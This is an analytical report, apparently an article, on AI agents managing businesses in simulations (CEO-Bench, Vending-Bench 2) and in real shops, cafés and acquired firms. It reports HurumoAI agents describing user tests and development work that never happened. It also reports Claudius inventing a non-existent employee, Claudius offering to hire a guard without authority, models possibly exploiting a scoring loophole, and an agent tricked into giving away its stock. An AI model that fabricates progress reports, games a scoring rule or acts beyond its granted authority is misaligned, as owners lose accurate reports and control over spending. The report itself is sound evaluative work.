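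The models' best runs overstate what a real owner could expect, because an owner would get only one run and couldn't choose the best of three. GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million once and went bankrupt twice, so its average was about $7.1 million. According to The Decoder, only Fable 5 finished above $1 million more than once, so the other two Opus 4.8 runs must have ended at or below $1 million, which puts its average below $10 million. Both averages are well under the baseline's $15.8 million, even in the version where the models did best. All the runs used the same random seed, so the differences came largely from the models' actions rather than from an easier or harder market.

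Fable 5's June score also partly reflects Opus 4.8, which handled some of the requests in two of the three runs. The other run stopped because Fable 5 refused to continue.

A change to the rules on usage limits could explain much of the later fall in scores. When a customer's plan allows too little usage, the simulator lowers the quality that the customer perceives. The June version subtracted a capped penalty, whereas the revised version multiplies quality by a factor that depends on the shortfall. Suppose a product has a quality of 10, a customer requires at least 7, and the maximum penalty is 2. Under the old rule, the company could offer almost no usage and still keep the customer, because perceived quality would only fall to 8. If the new rule halved quality to 5, the customer would leave.

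Plans with low usage limits would have been very profitable under the old rule. Computing for customers makes up 72 per cent of all costs in Chen and colleagues' estimate of the cost of serving the whole market. The baseline's score is the same in both versions, which fits this explanation if the baseline's usage limits were always generous enough to avoid the penalty. The score would also be the same if nobody had rerun the baseline, so the explanation isn't certain. If it is right, the June scores partly measured how well models exploited a loophole, like those Raghuvanshi and colleagues had to close in their simulated clothing shop.

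The same estimate puts the most that NovaMind could finish with at about $2.2 billion, far more than any of these results. That figure is a poor standard for a manager because the plan behind it starts ten research projects on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, when the company has $1 million.

### What the fixed rules show about specialised control

The winning baseline is simple. It sells three plans, at $12, $25 and $55 a month, and never changes the prices. It targets one customer group, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. Support spending grows with the number of subscribers, and capacity follows recent usage. The baseline stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research, makes no deals with large customers and ignores social media.

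The baseline had two advantages over every model. Chen and colleagues tried 24 combinations of prices, target groups, spending levels and cash limits on the same random seed that the models faced and reported the best, so they could pick settings that suited that particular market. The baseline also took the best advertising channel for its customer group from a table inside the simulator, while the models had to find it by spending money.

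Twenty-four runs of 500 days come to about 33 years of running the same company. A real start-up can't get that experience, so the baseline doesn't show that a specialised controller would beat a general model in an unfamiliar business. A fairer comparison would choose the controller's settings on some simulated markets and test them on others, without the hidden table, and would give the general models as much practice as the controller.

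The baseline shows that a good strategy for NovaMind can be simple. The leading models could have picked one customer group, invested heavily in it and otherwise left the company alone. This strategy is risky, because the baseline's development and advertising would use up $900,000 in about four months if no customers paid. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to cut spending after each setback. It survived all three June runs but never finished with more than $390,000.

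Fixed rules may therefore suit businesses that somebody has already run many times. A supplier that had managed hundreds of subscription companies could learn which settings usually work and sell them, much as a franchisor sells its manual. The scripted checklist that beat Raghuvanshi and colleagues' trained model in every scenario is further evidence for this, although in both cases the people who wrote the rules knew how the simulator worked.

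A general model could also write the rules itself. During its best June run, Opus 4.8 built a small simulation of the company's customers and used it to forecast cash under several scenarios. With a good enough forecast, a model could search for a simple policy, let ordinary code carry it out and step in only when conditions changed. Daily control would then be specialised, but it would depend on a general model's ability to find the policy.

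An owner has little financial reason to prefer the rule-based baseline. Fable 5's best June run cost $386 in model fees, which is trivial for a company with $1 million in the bank. Reliability is a better reason, since the baseline will do the same thing every time.

### Learning what the market hides

Chen and colleagues compared the June models on several skills that might explain success. One was finding the best of five advertising channels. A model that chose at random would put 20 per cent of its advertising spending on the best channel, and most models did worse than that. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better, and they also forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead more accurately.

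Two of the other measures are cruder. Chen and colleagues measured how quickly a model adapted by checking when the word "competitor" first appeared in its files, and they judged planning partly by how often it wrote "if". A model that writes long, cautious notes might score well on both without managing the company any better.

The advertising result matters more because similar failures occur in other simulations. In *FM-Bench* (2026), 15 leading models each ran a football club for 20 simulated years, and none learned the hidden market prices despite repeated feedback on their dealings. This failure resembles the poor bargaining in E-Commerce Bench and is what Byrnes's argument would predict.

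Part of the problem may be how models keep notes. In *FM-Bench*, how a model managed and how disciplined it was about memory predicted how well it would do, while its size, price and developer did not. In NovaMind, a model that finds a good advertising channel but doesn't write it down has lost the discovery by the following week. Improving notes would be much easier than developing a new kind of AI, so these results don't settle whether Byrnes is right about the limits of language models.

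### Shorter runs and other scaffolds

Models also struggle over shorter horizons. Chen and colleagues told models to make as much money as possible in 50 days. In June, GPT-5.5 was the only model to finish with a profit, according to The Decoder, but no model made a profit in the revised version.

Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are bad at coordinating decisions, even towards a short-term goal. The test is hard to interpret because 50 days may be too short for investment to pay off. The rule-based baseline would itself have spent about $340,000 on development, advertising and support by then. But the models knew the deadline, and a sensible manager who saw no way to earn the money back in time would have spent very little and finished with close to $1 million.

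The scaffold also made a large difference. For the main results, Chen and colleagues used a minimal scaffold that lets the model run commands and read and edit files. When they ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the models took far fewer actions and made less money. The June version reported the same result for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering made the models less active as managers.

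Taking many steps isn't enough to run a company well. GLM 5.1 took the most steps in June, at 51.5 a week, and went bankrupt every time, while Opus 4.8 took only 10.8. Programming scaffolds aren't always worse for business work, since Astra did better at building spreadsheets in Codex than in ChatGPT. But building a spreadsheet resembles a programming job, with a clear request and a finished product, whereas a company needs attention every week, even when nobody asks.

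This supports the general view in one respect. The minimal scaffold contains no method for running a company, yet it did better than scaffolds tuned for another profession. A scaffold written by experienced managers might do better still.

### A year with a vending machine

Models do better in a business that pays back quickly. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge, deliver something other than what they promised or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

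On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Even the model in tenth place, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged $7,343, nearly 15 times the starting balance. Because these figures are averages, they are better evidence of reliability than the best runs at NovaMind. The table predates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, according to a trend line that Andon Labs fitted to the record-setting models.

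The two tests rank some models in opposite orders. Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 with the vending machine, and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524. In the June version of *CEO-Bench*, Opus 4.7 never finished above $390,000, while GPT-5.5 reached $21.3 million in its best run. Caution works well in a business that sells its stock within days of buying it. A company that has to spend for months before it earns anything needs a manager who will take larger risks. GPT-5.5 took those risks and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. An owner therefore can't assume that a model that runs a small shop well is ready to manage a growing software company.

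GPT-6 Astra's profit is about $41 a day, far too little to pay a human manager in San Francisco. A model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a year of running the machine. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $600 to $1,000, leaving most of the profit. If real machines worked like the simulated one, AI might first take over businesses too small to employ a manager, without putting any managers out of work.

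Other simulations cover parts of management that NovaMind lacks. In one version of Andon Labs' test, several models run vending machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* puts a model in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 months. The model has to keep enough cash available, close the books and decide when to ask for loans or sell shares as the economy changes. Raising money is a large part of many founders' work, but Chen and colleagues left it out of NovaMind to keep each run affordable.

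### What a simulated company leaves out

Designers of these simulations have to decide how the other people in the market behave. In the original Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers. Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises, so they mostly use fixed formulas. When NovaMind negotiates with a large customer, each of the customer's counter-offers moves closer to the most it would pay. A buyer with a limit of $100 a seat might offer $60, then $80, then $90, and stop replying after a set number of turns. Neither unrealistic promises nor good arguments can sway this buyer, so a model could do well against it without being able to sell to a person.

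The product is simplified even more, since NovaMind's software has no features, only a quality score that rises when the company spends money on it. Chen and colleagues explain that they found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing a product. They therefore left out the founder's most important decision, what to make. Development spending always raises quality, with diminishing returns, whereas a real start-up can spend its whole budget building something nobody wants.

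Finding new customers is also easier in the simulation than in a real business. A model that pays for market research at NovaMind discovers new customer groups, always in the same order if the random seed is the same. The founder of the landlord app could not have bought a list that included the letting agents who took it up. A model could therefore be good at deciding how much to spend on research and still miss an opportunity like that one.

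Scoring by the final cash balance rewards some behaviour that owners would dislike. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished their best June runs with broadly similar amounts of cash, but Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers midway and switched to cutting expenses, while GPT-5.5 kept customers throughout. A company with 20,000 customers paying $15 a month would collect another $300,000 in the month after the test ended, but the score doesn't include that money. Huang's short-lived app could do very well in this kind of test. The test would be a better measure of who can run a company if the score included what a buyer would pay for the business on the last day.

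These simulations leave out almost all of the law. Chen and colleagues omit compliance and security, so a model can't lose NovaMind's money by breaking a privacy rule or leaking customers' data. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the instructions state that only the model's bank balance counts. Refusing every refund would raise that balance unless the simulator made refusals cost money in some other way. A real customer could complain to the card company or go to court, and the owner might be held responsible for what the model did.

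Good results in a simulation could also come from the overfitting that Zeng and colleagues warn about. Testing a model with real customers is slower and more expensive, and no one can replay the same year to see whether the result was luck. But real customers can reject a product for reasons that no designer thought of. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models try to sell their own business ideas to real customers.

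## AI running shops and acquired businesses

AI systems have managed a handful of small businesses with real customers. In each one, people supplied the idea, the premises or the existing customers, so the AI did not have to start a business from nothing. The best documented is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025.

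### A shop in the lunchroom

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

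Claudius was good at finding unusual products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it soon found two sellers of Dutch goods. But the shop lost money, and its value fell most steeply because of metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then sold them for less than it paid.

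It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that costs $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It only once raised a price because of high demand. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

Claudius also reduced its profits by offering a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers. On an item that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

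On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what caused this. That would worry an owner more than a pricing mistake, because an owner can't write a rule to prevent a fault that nobody understands.

### What each addition did

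Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions would prevent many of these mistakes, so it added both for the second phase. It also replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the business had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Anthropic made these changes in overlapping steps, and its employees, who were the customers, also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Nobody can therefore say exactly how much each change contributed.

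The new tools mostly gave Claudius information it had lacked. It could always see what it had paid for an item, look up prices and delivery dates in a web browser, and keep records of customers, suppliers and orders. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything. Anthropic still did not let Claudius pay for purchases itself, so it had to ask a person each time.

Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. Petersson, whose company helped run the experiment, expects better models to make such constraints unnecessary, but in this shop a better model apparently still benefited from one.

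Claudius also got a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it. Seymour also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour's management.

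Seymour's work was also unreliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic eventually curbed this with firmer instructions.

Clothius, which designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, was more successful, and many of its products made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, particularly after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

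The contrast between Seymour and Clothius fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams of agents did well only when the work divided naturally. Clothius could design T-shirts without knowing much about the snack shelf, but Seymour needed the same judgement to decide on refunds that Claudius lacked, and it shared most of Claudius's weaknesses because it ran on the same model. Clothius may also have succeeded because it had design tools and employees liked merchandise. Giving Claudius the same tools would have tested whether a separate agent was necessary.

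None of these agents had special training for its role, so Project Vend doesn't test specialised models. It does suggest that an owner gains more from adding a separate agent with its own job and tools than from adding one to manage the existing agent.

Even with these improvements, the agents were easy to fool. An employee proposed fixing the price of onions for January, and Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

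Outsiders did worse damage when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Few shops have customers this determined to trick the manager, but a manager known for giving things away would soon attract some.

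### A shop and a café with employees

Andon Labs later gave AI agents premises and staff. Fortune (2026) describes each business as a team of agents, in which a lead agent acts as chief executive and others handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. As described, this structure resembles BCG's AI-only firm, except that people do the physical work.

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Andon Labs supplied a three-year lease, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported less than two weeks after the opening that Luna had also made scheduling mistakes and placed large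 orders the shop didn't need. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

The founders were right. In September, Slashdot quoted a report from the news site SFGate that Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. At a loss of $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last seven and a half months.

The size of the loss depends on whether Luna pays the shop's rent of $7,500 a month. If it does, five months of rent would explain almost the whole fall. But Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that the shop had its rent and operations covered for three years. If somebody else pays the rent, the first five months cost closer to $77,500, less the value of the unsold stock.

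Poor choice of stock is one likely reason for the loss. SFGate's reporter found board games, random paperbacks, soap dispensers and very few snacks, and saw no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Taking orders by telephone can't help either. The reporter had to order a soft drink from Luna this way, although a clerk was standing at the counter, and Luna misheard the brand name "Olipop" as "lollipop".

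That clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the job was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while the clerks do the physical work. The clerk sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room, because that would leave nobody watching the sales floor. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked for it to be removed. But the clerk called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

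In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a lateness policy and then forgotten it. According to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna only really made the decision if the reviewers would also have accepted a recommendation to keep the employee. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, so it could hardly have left the decision to Luna.

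Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The company does have a product to market, since in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, a version of the platform it uses to run its own businesses. But screens in the shop show every sale to the dollar, so the marketing at least includes unflattering figures. Publicity is a bigger problem for the experiment, because if a shop attracts reporters by failing, its owner has less reason to correct the stock than the owner of an ordinary shop.

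The company's café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). An agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, found coffee suppliers, set the menu prices and applied for food permits. It hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack, and rejected some applicants as underqualified for speciality coffee.

Mona also made two inventive deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* put revenue for the first 14 days at more than $4,000. If that includes both deals, they made up nearly a third of it, and the café still had to cover the cost of making the 300 coffees.

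"Boomed" seems too strong given the figures reported a week later. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (Brooks, 2026) covered the café on 11 May. At about that time, according to UNB, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Mona's early tasks had included a $13,000 deposit. If the deposit came out of the same budget, the café may get back most of the money spent. Three weeks of trading is too short to show whether the café will ever make a profit.

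Mona was worse at buying for the kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas now display such purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

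### Businesses that already had customers

A manager who takes over an existing business doesn't have to guess whether anyone wants the product. In July 2026, Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it would spend up to $1 million to buy a small software or online retail business and double that business's revenue within six months. By 9 November it had bought three businesses and introduced Steve-001, the system that runs them.

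Steve differs from Claudius and Luna because much of its method is explicit. Skyfall AI describes it as a team of specialist agents, with a simulation of the business and a set of rules that limit what the agents can do. A decision goes through four steps:

1. Steve uses the simulation, which represents how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another, to compare possible actions. Each proposal can carry a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence.
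2. A policy engine checks the proposal's type, cost and effect on customers against the owner's rules. It then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it.
3. The agents carry out the approved action.
4. Steve compares the result with the forecast, then revises the simulation or changes its own instructions and division of work.

An owner could, for example, let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 and require approval for anything larger. This is a stricter check than Seymour Cash provided, because persuading Steve wouldn't raise the limit. It would do less to prevent many foolish $29 refunds, unless the owner also capped the total.

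The specialist agents had trouble working together, which is consistent with Ngo's argument that narrow services would be hard to combine. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing the job back and forth because one of them lacked the access to make the change and neither took responsibility for it. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. This was a sensible fix, but it gave one agent authority over the others, which moves the system a little closer to having a general manager.

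BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reports that Skyfall's co-founder Sam Pasupalak wants to prove that systems built around world models, such as Steve's simulation, plan better over long periods than language models do. The two approaches overlap, because an ordinary language model can also make and use a world model without a special product around it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, built its own simulation of the customers while running NovaMind.

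*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 per cent, another was 3 per cent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall supplied these figures. It keeps the businesses anonymous and gives growth rates without revenue in dollars, so a rise from $500 a month to $1,139 would look the same as one from $50,000 to $113,850.

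Some of the growth may also have come before Steve took over. Skyfall describes the first business's growth as 2.3 times "over the last quarter", which matches the 127.7 per cent, but says that Steve had run the first two businesses for "over two months".

Skyfall says that revenue at the second business has stabilised after five years of decline. This could be an improvement even though revenue is lower than at purchase. If revenue had been falling by 2 per cent a month, it would have dropped about 4 per cent in two months under the old management, so a fall of 3 per cent would be slightly better than expected. Skyfall doesn't give the earlier rate of decline, which a buyer would need to judge the change.

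The combined result depends on the sizes of the two businesses. If they started at the same size, their total revenue rose by about 62 per cent. If the shrinking one started ten times larger, the total rose by 9 per cent.

Higher revenue may not mean higher profit either. Suppose the first business's revenue rose from $10,000 to $22,770 a month because Steve spent an extra $15,000 a month on advertising. Steve would have exceeded Skyfall's target but left the owner $2,230 a month worse off, before counting the cost of running the agents.

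According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, the July plan leaves legal duties, banking and taxes to people, and a human owner sets Steve's goals and approves the most important decisions. PYMNTS explains that investors might still be interested in such a system because a firm that buys small companies has to pay someone to manage each one, and that expense makes many purchases unattractive. Steve could make more of them worthwhile without being a brilliant manager, as long as it cost little and needed little of the owner's time.

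The table compares the cases so far.

| Case | System | What people did | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | One general model with basic tools | Restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler | About a month | Loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | General models in separate roles, with better tools and procedures | Made purchases, delivered goods and stepped in when customers tricked the agents | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
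| Andon Market | General model leading a team of agents | Served customers, stocked shelves and reviewed the dismissal | Five months to September 2026 | Balance down by $40,000 |
| Andon Café | General model leading a team of agents | Made and served all food and drink | About three weeks to May 2026 | Below break-even |
| Steve-001 | Specialist agents with a simulation and fixed rules | Set goals and approved major decisions | Just over two months for two businesses | Revenue up 127.7 per cent in one and down 3 per cent in the other; no profit figures |

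The most specialised system has the best headline result, but it also had the easiest start, since its businesses already had products and paying customers. The table doesn't show how much of the result is due to the system rather than the businesses it ran.

### Judgement and missing tools

Owners can fix some of these failures with better software, but others will remain until the model improves. Checking whether the agent had the information it needed when it went wrong helps to tell the two kinds apart.

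Claudius could have sold the Irn-Bru at a profit, because the customer had offered $100 and a web search would have found the drink for $15. It could also have searched for the cost of metal cubes before quoting prices for them, but it didn't. The second phase improved results partly by instructing it to look up costs. By contrast, a shopkeeper that can't see what it paid for its stock will sometimes sell at a loss however good its judgement is, and showing it the cost fully solves that part of the problem.

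The incident with the eggs in Stockholm involved both kinds of failure. Mona may not have had a list of the kitchen's equipment when it ordered them, and a list would be easy to supply. But Mona suggested the oven after the staff had told it about the stove, so the second mistake was its own.

Software could probably fix memory failures like Luna's forgotten policy. A weekly reminder to compare the attendance records with the policy would have caught the lateness long before the seventeenth time. Pandey describes the wider problem that agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. Reminders work for duties that somebody can list in advance, but they don't help an agent notice that the shop has been empty all afternoon and ask why.

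Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its errors because developers train models to be helpful, and a helpful model gives customers what a friend would give them. More tools won't change that, and neither will a new job title, as Seymour showed. As a longer-term fix, Anthropic suggests training models specifically to manage businesses, with rewards for sound decisions. If this works, the best AI shopkeeper would be a general model with specialised training, like Intercom's support agent. Bansal and colleagues got small and uncertain gains from such training, so the first attempts may not achieve much.

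Newer general models may also be better at running a business. Project Vend and Andon Market both began on models that Anthropic has since surpassed, so their losses are weak evidence about what an AI manager starting today could do.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments had a person run a similar business under the same conditions. This gap matters most for Andon Market, because many human owners also lose money in a gift shop's first months. Luna's loss alone doesn't show that a human manager with $100,000 and a shop on the same street would have done better, though SFGate's account of the stock suggests that one probably would have.

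A fair test would use perhaps ten similar shops and assign five at random to human managers and five to agents. Both groups would need the same money, staff, suppliers and powers. If the agents need approval for each purchase, the human managers should too. The test should last at least a year, since a gift shop may earn much of its profit at Christmas. The researchers should report results for every shop, including those that closed early.

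The accounts would also have to include the hours people spend helping the agent. Suppose a human manager costs $6,000 a month, while an agent costs $1,000 in model fees and needs help from staff who cost $100 an hour. If both run the shop equally well, the agent is cheaper only if it needs less than 50 hours of help a month. Anthropic and Andon Labs describe a lot of human help in Project Vend but don't give the number of hours, so readers can't tell whether Claudius was cheaper than a human manager would have been.

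Small software companies would be easier to compare than shops, because location hardly matters and an owner can track every sale. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups for Steve to run. It would learn far more about Steve if it instead bought ten at half the price each and gave five of them, chosen at random, to human managers. It could then compare Steve's results with theirs, which it can't do with another growth rate from Steve's companies alone.

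## AI starting businesses with real money

Skyfall's Steve-001 took over businesses that already had customers, and Andon Labs gave its shop and café agents premises to work in. Founders usually start without customers or premises. In Make Me a Million-Bench, which began on 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had to think up five businesses, build them and sell to real customers, with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, but together they had made 12 sales. A similar test of seven models a few months earlier had produced no sales.

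### The rules and the results

Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. The businesses ran on Andon Labs' Pion platform. Each had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and an email address, and its agent could start other agents to help. There were four main rules:

- The agents could not approach strangers to sell to them, which salespeople call cold outreach.
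- Customers had to be able to get a refund easily.
- The product had to reach the customer within 24 hours.
- It had to be something the customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

The delivery rule favours documents and small services over anything that takes weeks to design or ship. The ban on cold outreach left the agents heavily dependent on advertising, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads.

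Andon Labs published these results for the 15 businesses:

| Model | Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
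| | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
| | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |
| | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |

Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit. Astra sold nothing but came first with an average loss of $89, followed by Fable with a loss of $203 and Neon with a loss of $256. A business that left its $1,000 in the bank would have done better than all 15, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model is the best founder.

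Astra had worked out that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Pessimism helped under this scoring system, but a founder who always acted on it would never discover a good business. Someone with $15,000 to invest would learn more from Fable, which lost $1,013 in total but found buyers for four of its five products.

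Together, the businesses took in $826 in revenue and lost $2,742, so they must have spent about $3,570. That is less than a quarter of their money, and none of them could have run out.

### Ideas and products

All three models managed the first two stages of founding, choosing 15 things to sell and putting up a website for each. Fable understood the rules well. Most of its revenue came from energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, and from funeral programmes. People who need either are often short of time, so a promise of 24-hour delivery is worth paying for.

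The seven models in the earlier test could also find something to offer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up CodeProbe, which checked the quality of public software projects. Grok 4.5 chose a service for rewriting CVs. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a company's landing page, the first page a visitor sees, within 48 hours. Many freelancers have had the same ideas, so Byrnes's argument about novelty hardly applies at this scale.

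In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI, a company in which every other member of staff was an AI agent. Ratliff wrote in *Wired* that the agents reported user tests and development work that had never happened. Gülen (2025) emphasised the disorder in *A reporter let AI agents run a fake company and chaos followed*, but after about three months HurumoAI had a working prototype of an app that wasted time online on the user's behalf and sent back a summary. Ratliff needed technical help from a student to get that far.

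Fable's Santa Picked Up shows that an idea can be easy to build but unviable as a business. Rescheck Desk's four sales brought in $316 and the two orders for funeral programmes $338, which leaves about $44 for Fable's other five sales. Santa Picked Up made four of those, so it earned at most about $11 from each, while its costs were at least $44 per sale. To break even on the same spending, it would have needed at least 20 sales. Better adverts might have helped a little, but the main mistake was paying to advertise such a cheap product.

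### One business's accounts

Same Day Funeral Programs lost the most of the 15 businesses. It took $338 from two orders and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. It therefore spent about $420 to win and fill each order, and received an average of $169. Five orders at that average would have just covered the same spending, if the extra three had cost nothing to fill.

Most of the $841 probably went to advertising. Opening a business was evidently cheap, since Exhibit Volume opened one and lost only $18 in total. Faisal also blames heavy advertising for Fable finishing behind Astra.

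Only 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At that rate, Fable's eleven sales would have taken about 650 clicks. The same number of clicks at 4 per cent would have brought about 26 sales, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be bad luck.

A normal conversion rate would have changed the accounts a good deal. If each business's sales had risen in the same proportion and its costs had stayed the same, the results would have been roughly as follows:

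| Business | Costs | Actual loss | Result at a 4 per cent conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheck Desk | $450 | $134 | Profit of about $290 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | $841 | $503 | Loss of about $50 |
| All five Fable businesses | $1,711 | $1,013 | Loss of about $70 |

Even with an ordinary conversion rate, Fable would therefore have fallen just short of breaking even overall. It also paid too much for its visitors, given what they spent. The five businesses paid up to $2.64 a click, but even at a 4 per cent conversion rate each click would have been worth about $2.54.

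Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. "Close" seems fair for Rescheck Desk, which needed only two more sales to make a profit, but it overstates how well Neon did, since its five businesses spent about $1,410 and made one sale, for $128.

The losses also leave out the cost of running the models. Andon Labs hasn't published that figure, but as a rough guide, the earlier test of seven models cost about $400 in model fees per agent over 72 hours. At that rate, 15 businesses would have added $6,000, more than twice the losses in the table. Fable 5.2 may cost more or less to run than those older models, but a business that takes in $316 in three days can't afford model fees close to $400.

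### Looking for customers without advertising

Bottleneck Labs, which ran the earlier test, had first tried something easier. In July, it asked GPT-5.6 Sol to spend 24 hours growing an existing business, GutCheck, a simple iPhone diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The idea and the product already existed, so this tested the model's ability to grow a business more than its ability to found one.

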